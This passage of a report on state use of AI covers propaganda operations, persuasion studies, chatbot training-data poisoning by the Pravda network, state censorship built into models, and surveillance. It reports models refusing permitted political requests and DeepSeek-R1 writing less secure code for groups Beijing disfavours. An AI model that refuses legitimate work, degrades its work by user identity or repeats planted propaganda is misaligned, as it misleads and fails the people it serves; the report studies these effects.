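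Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency who now directs a Vanderbilt institute, said the efficiency, speed and scale of developing and delivering messages were like nothing seen before. The GoLaxy documents are good evidence of what the company was building and offering, but weaker evidence that it was used. They contain no independent measure of whether anyone in Taiwan changed their mind. The Diplomat's *For Beijing’s Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) treats the company as part of a wider Chinese turn to generative AI, which is probably right about how messages are produced.

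In August 2024 the Australian security firm CyberCX reported that a language model apparently controlled Green Cicada, a network of at least 5,000 X accounts. The accounts mostly reworded and replied to posts about divisive American politics. Faulty output exposed the network, and CyberCX found signs of a link to Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu. This is evidence that the network was deployed and used to some extent, but it attracted little attention from real people and could have been an experiment. The link to Zhipu does not by itself establish that the Chinese government ordered it.

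Local models also hide an operation from AI companies. OpenAI discovered the Burke Institute because its operators used ChatGPT for a minor task.

### Experiments on persuasion

Controlled experiments avoid the problem of distribution by paying people to read or listen. In an early one, published in 2024 as *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, Josh Goldstein and colleagues took six articles from covert Russian and Iranian campaigns and had GPT-3, a 2020 model, write new articles making the same points. Among 8,221 Americans, 24% of those who read nothing agreed with an article's main claim, compared with 47% of those who read the original propaganda and 44% of those who read GPT-3's version. When people improved the instructions or picked the best output, GPT-3's articles were as persuasive as the originals.

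*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that conversations with an AI model moved political opinion 41–52% further than reading a static message from the same model. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with 19 models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The most persuasive set-up moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start. About 36–42% of the effect remained after a month.

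In the same study, extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing them to fill their replies with facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the message to the individual added less than one point, which casts doubt on fears about detailed personal profiles like GoLaxy's. With the right training, a small open-weight model became about as persuasive as GPT-4o, a leading commercial model of the time, so a government does not need the best AI for this purpose. The more persuasive set-ups also produced more false claims.

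Effects were smaller when people already had strong views. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for a candidate in the 2024 presidential election. The chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, where participants had probably heard fewer of the arguments, the shift was about ten points.

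### From the laboratory to an election

None of these figures is a share of votes. A voter can move from 20 to 24 on a scale of support for Harris and still vote for Trump. The participants had also agreed to take part, and they gave the chatbot several minutes of attention without hearing from the other side. In a real campaign, most people scroll past political messages, and opponents respond to them.

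Field studies have generally found much smaller effects. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns and estimated that contact and advertising had, on average, no persuasive effect on general-election votes. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) tested a foreign operation directly by matching survey responses from about 1,500 Americans to the Russian posts in their Twitter feeds in 2016. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and most of it went to strong Republicans. They found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes. The study could have missed a small effect, and it did not cover the leaked Democratic emails, which news outlets reported on for months.

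An example with invented numbers shows why a strong laboratory result can shrink so much in practice. Suppose a foreign campaign puts posts in front of 500,000 people in a country of ten million voters, and 2% of them have a long conversation with one of its AI characters. That makes 10,000 conversations. If 5% of these people change their vote and 40% of those stay persuaded until polling day, the campaign gains 200 votes, or 0.002% of the electorate. Publishing ten times as many posts would add votes only if more people saw them.

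The cost of reaching people also matters. Zhongren Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated from experiments with 10,417 people that persuading one voter with a chatbot would cost $48–74, compared with about $100 for traditional campaigning. They thought campaigns could currently expand traditional methods much more easily, because few voters choose to argue with a campaign's chatbot.

The laboratory results apply better to an operation that can start conversations through an existing relationship. An exile network aligned with the Iranian opposition group MEK came close to running one. It copied a real activist's Telegram account, had Claude study about 8,400 of his posts to imitate his style, and used the model to talk politics with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to a model. Anthropic did not measure whether any of them changed their views. The method is also hard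 to expand, because each conversation depends on an identity the target already trusts.

An operation can also do damage without changing anyone's political opinions. The fake recording about water in La Paz needed only to frighten people for a few hours during a protest. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that influence should be measured by comparing what people did with what they would probably have done otherwise. By that standard, an assessor could look for a rush to buy bottled water. Such evidence would be more useful than a count of views or a survey of opinion, but public reports on the 2026 operations contain almost none. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) likewise treats the greater quantity and quality of AI propaganda as established, but its effect on public opinion as an open question.

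### Seeding chatbots with propaganda

A propagandist who cannot attract readers might try to reach them through a chatbot they already trust. A model can pick up false claims from web pages in its training data or retrieve them when it searches the internet. Unlike a government shaping the models built in its own country, the propagandist needs no access to the developer.

The best-known attempt is the Pravda network, about 150 sites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites have few human visitors, so researchers suspected that they were meant mainly for software. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network and found that the chatbots repeated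 the claims in about a third of 450 answers.

Maxim Alyukov and colleagues got a much lower figure later that year. They put 13 questions to four chatbots and collected 416 answers, of which 5% repeated disinformation and 8% cited a Pravda site. The chatbots cited these sites mainly when asked about obscure claims that few reliable outlets had covered. The researchers attributed these results to gaps in the available information and saw little sign of successful manipulation.

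The wording of the questions explains part of the difference. NewsGuard asked only about claims it knew the network had spread, and some of its questions took the claim for granted or asked the chatbot to write it up as news. In October 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research group, asked four chatbots 300 questions about the war in Ukraine and also found that wording affected the answers. The chatbots cited sources linked to the Russian state in about 11% of answers to neutral questions and about 24% of answers to questions that asked for pro-Russian material.

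The two explanations are also compatible. A network that publishes in many languages can deliberately fill the gaps before a reliable outlet does, and cheap AI translation helps. The Soufan Center (2026) wrote in February that chatbots still sometimes linked to material from foreign information operations. Nobody has measured how often ordinary users ask the questions that produce these answers. If one conversation in 100,000 touches on such a claim, even a 33% failure rate would affect about three conversations in a million. That share could rise sharply in a crisis, when many people ask about an event before reporters have checked it.

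### Covert operations by democracies

Elected governments also run covert influence operations abroad. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had used at least 300 fake accounts to disparage China's Sinovac vaccine in the Philippines, from the spring of 2020 to mid-2021. The campaign predated today's language models. In 2022 Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory described pro-Western accounts aimed at the Middle East and Central Asia, some with computer-generated faces. Most of their posts got only a handful of likes or shares. Meta later traced part of that network to people associated with the US military.

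Israel provides the clearest cases involving generative AI. In 2024 OpenAI and Meta banned Stoic, an Israeli political marketing firm that had used AI to write articles, comments and biographies for fake accounts. The New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had paid about $2 million for the campaign, which pressed American legislators to support the war in Gaza. The ministry denied involvement. In October 2025 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described more than 50 X accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. The accounts posted an apparently AI-generated video of an Israeli strike on Tehran's Evin prison while the real attack was under way. Citizen Lab thought the most likely source was an Israeli government agency or its contractor, but could not prove it.

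Evidence on current American use of AI is thinner. The Intercept reported in 2024 that US special forces wanted technology for creating convincing fake people online, which is evidence of intent rather than use. CSIS's *Channeling Augustus* discusses how the United States could use AI agents in offensive information operations, but it is commentary and does not document an actual operation.

An assessor applying the government test should therefore not assume that a constrained government won't run covert campaigns. American institutions imposed some restraint, in that the Pentagon ordered a review of its secret online operations, but only after outsiders exposed the accounts in 2022. The review did nothing for Filipinos who had already read that the vaccine was unsafe.

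## Government positions built into AI models

A government that can shape the model behind a popular chatbot can spread its positions to people who ask ordinary questions and don't know that it influenced the answers.

### How a government's line gets into a model

A developer first trains a model to predict text from a large collection of documents, mostly web pages. If the developer leaves out pages that the authorities dislike, the model learns little about the subjects they cover. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require lawful training data. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, quote the country's internet regulator as reporting that the company BaiChuan "stopped using questionable data sources" in a 2025 enforcement campaign.

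The developer then trains the model on examples of good answers, or rewards the answers that graders prefer. This training can teach the model to refuse to answer questions about a protest. The Chinese rules require developers to retrain their models as one way to prevent illegal content, which includes anything that harms "the nation's image".

A company can also filter a chatbot's inputs and outputs without changing the model. The chatbots of Baidu, DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot and Alibaba variously block the user's question, the results of a web search or the finished answer. Some have sent nearly complete answers to the user's computer without displaying them.

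Finally, a government's position can enter a model without anyone planning it, because developers collect freely available text and governments publish theirs for free. For *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They matched 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still take in most of the copies.

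The researchers tested the effect of such text by training Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, further on it. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates had a weaker effect, so the scripts themselves made a difference. This is good causal evidence, but the version of Llama 2 they used was small and had been trained on little Chinese text, and a few thousand articles would probably matter less in a large commercial model.

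American companies do not publish their training data, so the evidence on their models is indirect. *Model Audit*, the team's 2026 rerun, found that all nine current models from American and Chinese companies described Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. This may be because Chinese-language writing is kinder to China, whatever the state does. But Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, reports that across 38 countries, the less press freedom a country has, the more favourably current models tend to describe its government in its own language compared with English (a correlation of −0.89). The team thinks this influence has so far been unintentional.

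Speakers of languages with little independent writing online are probably the most exposed. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of the Uyghur web text available for training.

### Separating the model from the service

An assessor can separate the filters from the other routes by downloading a model's weights and running them on an independent computer. If the online chatbot refuses a question that the downloaded copy answers, the service blocked it. If both refuse, the refusal is probably in the weights. The difference matters abroad because a filter affects only the company's own service, while a restriction in the weights is present in every copy of the model (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*).

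A local test sometimes gives a clue to how the restriction got into the weights. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, tested a downloaded copy of DeepSeek-R1 by asking it to write software for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. The model refused 45% of the time, often after its visible reasoning had set out a detailed plan. Missing training data cannot explain this, since the model could plan the work. Later training is the more likely cause.

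### The US government's tests

In September 2025, CAISI published its first test for party positions, which put 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations to locally run models in Chinese and English. In Chinese, the original DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.3%, its May 2025 update 25.7%, and the American reference models between 1.4% and 3.6%. The later DeepSeek V3.1 scored 12% in Chinese and 5% in English, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. V3.1's Chinese score was less than half that of the May update, which is at odds with Remler's claim that Chinese models' ideological alignment with the party "is deepening with every new model".

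NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a follow-up from December 2025, defines these scores as the average share of the party's listed talking points that an answer agrees with. News reports usually present them as the share of answers that repeat propaganda. Suppose each question has four talking points. A model that repeats one in every answer scores 25%, and so does a model that repeats all four in a quarter of its answers and none in the rest. The second model would give slanted answers to far fewer people, but those people would get the complete party line rather than a slight slant.

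A talking point also had to be false or misleading to count. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes the narratives as "inaccurate and misleading", and states that CAISI built its private tests with academic institutions and other federal agencies. American officials therefore helped decide which claims about China were misleading. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, responded to the results by calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The US government's interest in the results cannot easily explain why R1's score nearly tripled after an update, since both versions were asked the same questions. It could affect the size of the gap between Chinese and American models, because all the questions were on subjects where Beijing has an official position to defend.

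The test could not have detected American bias. A test that could would list claims by US officials that good evidence contradicts, such as the 2003 claim that Iraq had stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons, and count how often each country's models repeated them. Scholars from several countries would need to agree on the list, and the graders should not know which model wrote an answer. American models would probably rarely repeat the Iraq claim, because American newspapers later reported at length that it was false. A better test would include subjects on which the US government and most of the American press still agree but foreign scholars disagree with them.

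In the December follow-up, which used more questions, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very little in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI's main 2026 assessments then focused on capabilities and security. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) and *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) report no test of political positions, and neither does the joint British-American assessment of Kimi K3.

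*Model Audit* covers one of these models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was the most favourable to China of the nine models in both languages. In English, it called China's political system a "whole-process people's democracy", the party's own phrase. An English-speaking user could therefore get much more of the party line from V4 Pro than one would expect from Kimi's 7%, though the two tests used different questions and scoring.

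### Independent tests

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, most of them from 2023. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3%. Some answers were false, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

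Pan and Xu also checked whether something other than censorship could explain the gap. If Chinese-language training data were the cause, Chinese models should behave much more like American ones in English, but changing the language made less difference than changing the model's country of origin. If weaker technology were the cause, the Chinese models should also do badly on harmless subjects, but the gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions. The version of ChatGLM they tested, the least restrictive Chinese model, was released before the 2023 rules took effect, although its academic origins might also explain why it was less restrictive. They do not claim to prove that regulation caused the refusals.

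Liu and colleagues tested this more precisely by keeping each request the same and changing only the country. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse a political request when it was set in China than when it was set in a foreign or fictional country. General caution would not explain this difference. The models also refused more often when the request would help people organise, even if the planned event was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors often tolerate criticism but remove posts that could bring crowds together. However, the models were less selective than the censors, because they also refused some requests for criticism that involved no organising.

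To compare models from more countries, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. Each model then rated, in a new conversation, how favourably it had described each figure. The method assumes no neutral position, so it shows only where models stand relative to each other. On the main scale, which ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, Google's Gemini was near the progressive end, and so was Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values. Jais from the United Arab Emirates and Silma from Saudi Arabia were at the conservative end. American models also differed from one another on progressive values.

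These results, from late 2024, show that national differences exist well beyond China, but not that governments cause them. Jais may reflect what people write in Arabic, its developer's choices or the preferences of the Emirati state. Waight and colleagues mention an American case that involved a company rather than a government. xAI admitted that a change to its Grok chatbot's software had steered answers towards a particular political topic.

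American models can also enforce other governments' restrictions, even if no government has asked them to. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, tested ten mostly American models on requests for material criticising political leaders. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries that punish such criticism and 14% of those about five freer countries, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and produced all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing, so developers can avoid the problem. Some refusals cited other countries' laws against insulting a monarch, although the board ran the tests from Australia, where those laws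 did not apply.

### Politics and insecure code

CrowdStrike's main finding was that political subjects could affect a task that had nothing to do with politics. Its researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and added descriptions of the customer that should have made no difference, such as "based in Tibet" or "run by Uyghurs". They ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations, which gave 30,250 programs per model. DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with security flaws 19% of the time when the prompt contained no such description, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

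That is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". Each combination produced only 250 programs, so the rise amounts to about 20 more flawed programs. If the 19% baseline also rests on 250 programs, a gap that large would occur by chance in roughly one or two of 120 comparisons, so the Tibet figure is weak evidence by itself. But CrowdStrike found significant effects for several subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, including Falun Gong and the Uyghurs, and that pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

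A second AI model graded the programs. It was 91% accurate at identifying flawed code in a sample of 85 programs that a person had also graded. It might have graded more harshly when the code itself mentioned Tibet. Repeating the study with such words removed before grading could test this.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to sabotage these customers. It suggests emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave one way unintentionally harms its behaviour on other tasks. A model trained to treat Falun Gong as bad might then do bad work for it. The training data may instead have contained fewer examples of good code connected with these places and groups, or the model may write less secure code when it also has to work out whether it may help. Repeating the test on a version from before the later training would help distinguish these explanations,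 because the effect should disappear if that training caused it.

The explanation affects how to classify the risk. Deliberate sabotage would be a state risk if the government had ordered it. An accidental side effect of censorship training would be a mixed risk, because it would result from both the government's rules and a fault in how models learn.

### Influence through adoption abroad

Chinese models accounted for 17.1% of the world's downloads of open models in 2025 and American ones for 15.7%, according to Geopolitical Monitor. Downloads are a poor measure of exposure to propaganda, because a single copy may serve a million people or never run. Many users also use the models for coding or customer service and seldom ask about political topics such as Taiwan.

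What the new owner does with a model partly determines whether the slant remains. In *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Albergotti (2026) describes a DeepSeek model that answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model distilled from it answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in such camps. CrowdStrike, however, found that another distilled model, a version of Meta's Llama trained on the answers of DeepSeek's R1, often had even stronger biases than R1. A buyer therefore has to test the copy it plans to use.

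The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* describes a Ugandan chatbot, built on Alibaba's Qwen-3, that repeats Beijing's preferred account of China and softens criticism of Uganda's government. The account of China probably comes from Qwen. The softened criticism could come from Qwen's general caution, but Ugandan text in the training data could also explain it, given what Waight and colleagues found about countries with little press freedom.

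Estonia's foreign intelligence service has reported a similar effect. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the service found that DeepSeek "conceals key information and inserts Chinese propaganda" when asked about Estonian security. DeepSeek's answers can also depend on the language of the question. Underreported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* reports that, in an audit by the non-profit Policy Genome, DeepSeek's answers about the war in Ukraine were mostly accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several in Russian supported the Kremlin's claims. The audit used only seven questions on the war, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

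All these studies measured what models wrote, not whether it changed readers' beliefs. The persuasion experiments described earlier show that chatbots can change opinions, but many of those chatbots were set up to persuade, and a slanted answer to a factual question may have a smaller effect. Users who do not expect persuasion have less reason to resist it, though. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people in a third country to use a Chinese or an American model for several months, then surveying their views and knowledge of China.

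Remler is right, in a limited sense, that wide adoption can help the party without any action by Beijing. Chinese law puts pressure on developers while they are building a model, and low prices and open weights then help the model spread abroad. No official has to choose a target or approve a message, so an investigator looking for an influence operation would find nothing.

But Beijing cannot steer this kind of influence very well, because it has no control over copies of the model on other people's machines. It can require changes in the next version, which will matter only if users upgrade. It has more control over the answers people get in the developer's own app, because the developer can change them overnight.

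An assessor should therefore ask how many people use the developer's service, how many run their own copies, and what each group asks about. A country where thousands of firms use Qwen to write software may be less exposed than one where a single Chinese-built chatbot answers schoolchildren's questions about history.

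## Surveillance and censorship at home

Governments that control what chatbots say usually also want to know what their citizens say and do, and AI can help them find out. This surveillance works in five steps. The authorities collect data, link it to a person, flag that person or a message as a risk, and send an officer or delete the message. Finally, other people hear what happened and become more careful.

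Suppose a student holds up a sign in a metro station. A camera films her, software matches her face to her identity card, and a police database shows that she went to a protest last year. An officer visits her parents. Her classmates hear about it and stay away from the next protest, so one visit may silence dozens of people.

Face recognition mostly improved the step of linking a recorded person to an identity. Without it, police who have footage of a stranger must find someone who knows her, or stop her and check her papers. Software can compare her face with millions of identity photographs in seconds. It also works on old footage, so police may still visit her a week later if she gets away on the day.

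Language models help more with flagging. Older filters searched for banned words, and Chinese internet users got round them with puns and soundalike words. A language model can use the rest of a conversation as context, so it is more likely to recognise that a joke about an ageing emperor is really about Xi Jinping. It can also condense years of messages, travel records and police notes into a page, so one officer can review many more people. In March 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was training a model on intercepted Palestinian calls and messages so that officers could ask it about individuals.

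### The Xinjiang platform

The best-documented system is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a database used by police in Xinjiang, north-west China, which predates today's language models. From late 2016 the Chinese government subjected 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in the region to mass detention and political indoctrination. Credible estimates put up to a million people in camps. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) explains how the database worked, based on a copy of the phone app that officials used with it. A Berlin security company reverse-engineered the app to find out what data it requested and what tasks it assigned.

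Officials entered details such as a person's height to the centimetre and the colour of their car. The platform also drew on street cameras, checkpoints, electricity records and devices that detect nearby phones by their wifi signals, and it linked the data to each person's national identity number. It flagged people who used more electricity than normal, carried a phone registered to someone else, or left their home district without permission. The app listed 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. Having a relative with a new phone number could also lead to an investigation.

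When the app flagged someone, it assigned an official to investigate, and police sent some of the people flagged to the camps. Others could not leave their home district or enter public places, because some checkpoints received the platform's warnings.

The app and local governments' accounts of officials using it are strong evidence that the platform was in use. But Human Rights Watch had no password and never saw live data, so it could not count the flags or tell how many were wrong. It is also unclear how much of the system used AI. A simple rule can pick out a high electricity bill, and people did much of the work by hand. Since 2014 the authorities had sent out 200,000 officials from government offices, state companies and other public bodies, many of whom helped collect the data.

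Data sharing with the rest of China seems to have been poor. When somebody dropped out of the platform's records, the official looking into it could choose "has left Xinjiang" from a menu. That option would have been unnecessary if the platform had received data from other regions.

Local officials also had reasons to report too much. The app scored them on the tasks they completed, and official documents said that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken". An official who let a suspect go therefore took a bigger risk than one who detained an innocent person. *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), reports that early versions of the platform wrongly classified some people as high risk, and that police had orders to follow it without question.

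### Automated censorship

Chinese censorship covers private messages as well as public posts. In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a WeChat user who joked about the conversation in a message to a colleague. The message vanished from the user's phone and never reached the colleague. This need not have involved advanced AI, since a filter for the word "immortality" would have had the same effect.

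Ryan and colleagues report that AI now does much of the online censorship in China. Software scans posts and deletes banned material within seconds, and people review the doubtful cases. More than 100 job advertisements for censors showed that companies still needed staff who understood satire, coded language and sudden changes in what was politically sensitive. Chinese law makes each company responsible for what its users post, so small firms buy censorship software from Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. These companies have little commercial reason to build good models for Uyghur or Tibetan. The state is paying for such models, with the declared aim of monitoring and controlling what people say in those languages.

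A leaked dataset shows in more detail how a language model sorts content for the authorities, or at least for someone with similar interests. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found it on an unsecured server linked to Baidu. The 300-gigabyte dataset contains 133,000 pieces of content and instructions, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025).

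The China Media Project (2025), a research group, examined a small part of it. Each article came with an instruction for a model to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator" and put the article into one of 38 categories, ranging from sport and culture to politics. Military matters, social developments and current affairs had the highest priority. Social developments included emergencies and disputes over people's livelihoods, the kind of news that has caused public anger in China before. The only specific example in the list was Taiwan's political situation. The model returned its answer in a format that other software could read.

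The model sorted articles by subject, apparently regardless of whether they were true. It processed a state bulletin about friendly Indian and Chinese soldiers in the same way as an article on North Korea that has since disappeared from the internet. The dataset is therefore good evidence that someone was using a language model to flag content, but it does not show what happened to the articles afterwards.

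It is also unclear who the user was. According to the instructions, the work is for monitoring public opinion. An expert told TechCrunch that China's internet regulator oversees "public opinion work" and that the term usually means censorship and propaganda. The China Media Project thought the data strongly suggested that Baidu was automating the job, but could not confirm that the data came from Baidu, and a server linked to the company might have belonged to one of its customers. Private firms also buy opinion monitoring to protect their brands. In 2013, local governments made up 57% of the industry's clients. The priority given to military news makes a government client more likely, but an assessor should record the user as unknown.

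Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, doubts that AI can handle all surveillance and censorship by itself. Scholars describe an "authoritarian data problem", in which the more a state represses speech, the fewer examples of dissent it has for training its software. People censor themselves or invent slang that the software misses. Adding posts from foreign platforms only partly helps, because people inside China write differently.

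This argument applies best to older software, which had to learn from thousands of labelled examples. A language model can follow written instructions like those in the leaked dataset, and its general training includes a lot of writing about politics. It will still miss new slang for a while, as well as protests without words, such as the blank sheets of paper people held up against Covid restrictions in 2022.

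Nobody outside the Chinese government seems to know whether AI has made political control cheaper. Law cites a Taiwanese institute's estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,189.9 billion. The estimate includes spending on far more than technology and is too old to show any effect of language models.

### Prosecutors, prisons and sales pitches

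Shanghai's prosecutors use the 206 System, which the company iFlyTek developed and the city launched in 2019. It checks whether the evidence is complete, which may help some defendants, and rates how dangerous a suspect is to society. Ryan and colleagues cite two academics with inside access who found that the system's advice on arrest and bail drew on more than 50 variables, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history. The defence received only the final recommendation, without the data or method behind it.

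Shanghai has since added language models, including DeepSeek, that recommend whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek. A prosecutor who wants to drop a case against the model's recommendation must give reasons and fill in an approval form for a senior official. This makes it easier to agree with the model even when the model is wrong. The trial is unlikely to correct a resulting mistake, since Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024. The courts already convicted nearly everyone before AI, and Ryan and colleagues accept that AI has increased existing dangers more than it has created new ones.

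Some products on sale probably do not work as advertised. Panyu Prison in Guangzhou introduced a roll-call camera that flagged prisoners who looked angry, and one vendor offers to score inmates for "viciousness". Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the research on facial expressions in 2019 and found that a face is not a reliable guide to what someone feels. Officials in Anhui say their system cuts the time prosecutors need to review a case by 50–70%, but faster reviews are not necessarily fairer or more accurate. A system that does not work can still frighten people, and prisoners who think a camera can detect anger will try to hide it.

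OpenAI has found that some of its users were planning or selling surveillance tools. In February 2025 it reported banning accounts that had used ChatGPT to write sales material and debug code for a tool that searched foreign social media for calls to protest against China. The sellers claimed that Chinese embassies and intelligence agents received the tool's reports, but OpenAI could not confirm this. In October 2025 the company described a user who wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn police when "high-risk" Uyghurs travelled.

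These cases rank near the bottom of the evidence grades because they show what somebody hoped to sell or build. OpenAI saw the paperwork, not the systems themselves. The protest-monitoring tool appeared to run on other companies' models, so banning the accounts would not have shut it down.

### Russia and Iran

Russian court records provide better evidence of actual use than most Chinese sources. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases in 2023 and found that face recognition had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Police had also begun using Moscow's metro cameras to detain people before they could reach a demonstration.

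In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police apparently used face recognition to help find him, and a court fined him. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. By then Russia had left the Council of Europe, the court's parent organisation, so the ruling did little to restrain its police.

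Iran relies more on informers. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that police and approved members of the public could use an app called Nazer to report a woman for not wearing a headscarf in a car. They entered the number plate, place and time, and the car's owner received a text message threatening to impound the vehicle. The mission also described drones over Tehran and face recognition at a university gate. The app completes every step from collecting data to deterrence with little or no AI. However, it links the offence to the car's owner, who may not have been in the car, whereas face recognition could identify the woman herself.

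### What better accuracy would change

An example with invented numbers shows how the technology test applies to face recognition. Suppose cameras scan a million people a day, and 100 of them are on a police list. The software recognises 90 of the 100 and wrongly matches one in every 1,000 of the others. Police then receive about 1,090 alerts a day, and more than nine in ten are for the wrong person. If better software wrongly matches only one person in 100,000, the false alerts fall from about 1,000 a day to about 10.

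This is an improvement if the list contains murderers. If it contains dissidents, about 990 innocent people a day still avoid a wrongful alert, but police who used to ignore most alerts can now follow up every one, which makes the 90 correct alerts much more dangerous to the people they identify. Wrongful arrests are a mixed risk, but the persecution of correctly identified people is a state risk. Whether more efficient repression also keeps a ruling party in power is a separate question.

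Better software would also not fix a bad rule. Flagging a Xinjiang family whose electricity use really had gone up was a correct result under the platform's rules. Police could not have used a more accurate system to determine whether the family was "untrustworthy", because the authorities used that word for all sorts of lawful behaviour.

### Surveillance by democracies

Elected governments also spy on their own people, sometimes illegally. From 2006 a secret American court repeatedly allowed the National Security Agency to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public learned this only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about it. An appeals court held in 2015 that the programme went beyond what the law allowed, and Congress ended it that year. A court opinion released in 2023 showed that the FBI had improperly searched a foreign intelligence database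 more than 278,000 times, including searches for people arrested at protests in 2020 and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

Ryan and colleagues write that such systems cause harm through neglect in pluralistic countries and by design in China. The phone programme does not fit that contrast, because officials designed and defended it for years. The difference from China was that Americans could challenge the programme once they knew about it, and they eventually won.

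The same difference appears in cases of mistaken identity. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after software wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to a shoplifter. He sued, and in a 2024 settlement the police agreed not to arrest anyone based on face recognition alone. A Uyghur wrongly flagged in Xinjiang had no such remedy. Human Rights Watch thought many, perhaps all, of the practices there broke Chinese law, but the police ministry answered only to the Communist Party.

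Elections give less protection to people who cannot vote in them. In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank cannot vote in Israeli elections. The pressure came from journalists and from Microsoft, which cut off some of the unit's services in September, though the unit could look for another supplier.

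### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute that led the Pentagon to drop Claude was also about domestic surveillance. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. When the Pentagon first asked for "all lawful uses" in autumn 2025, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight autonomously, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance "that existing law was not written to address".

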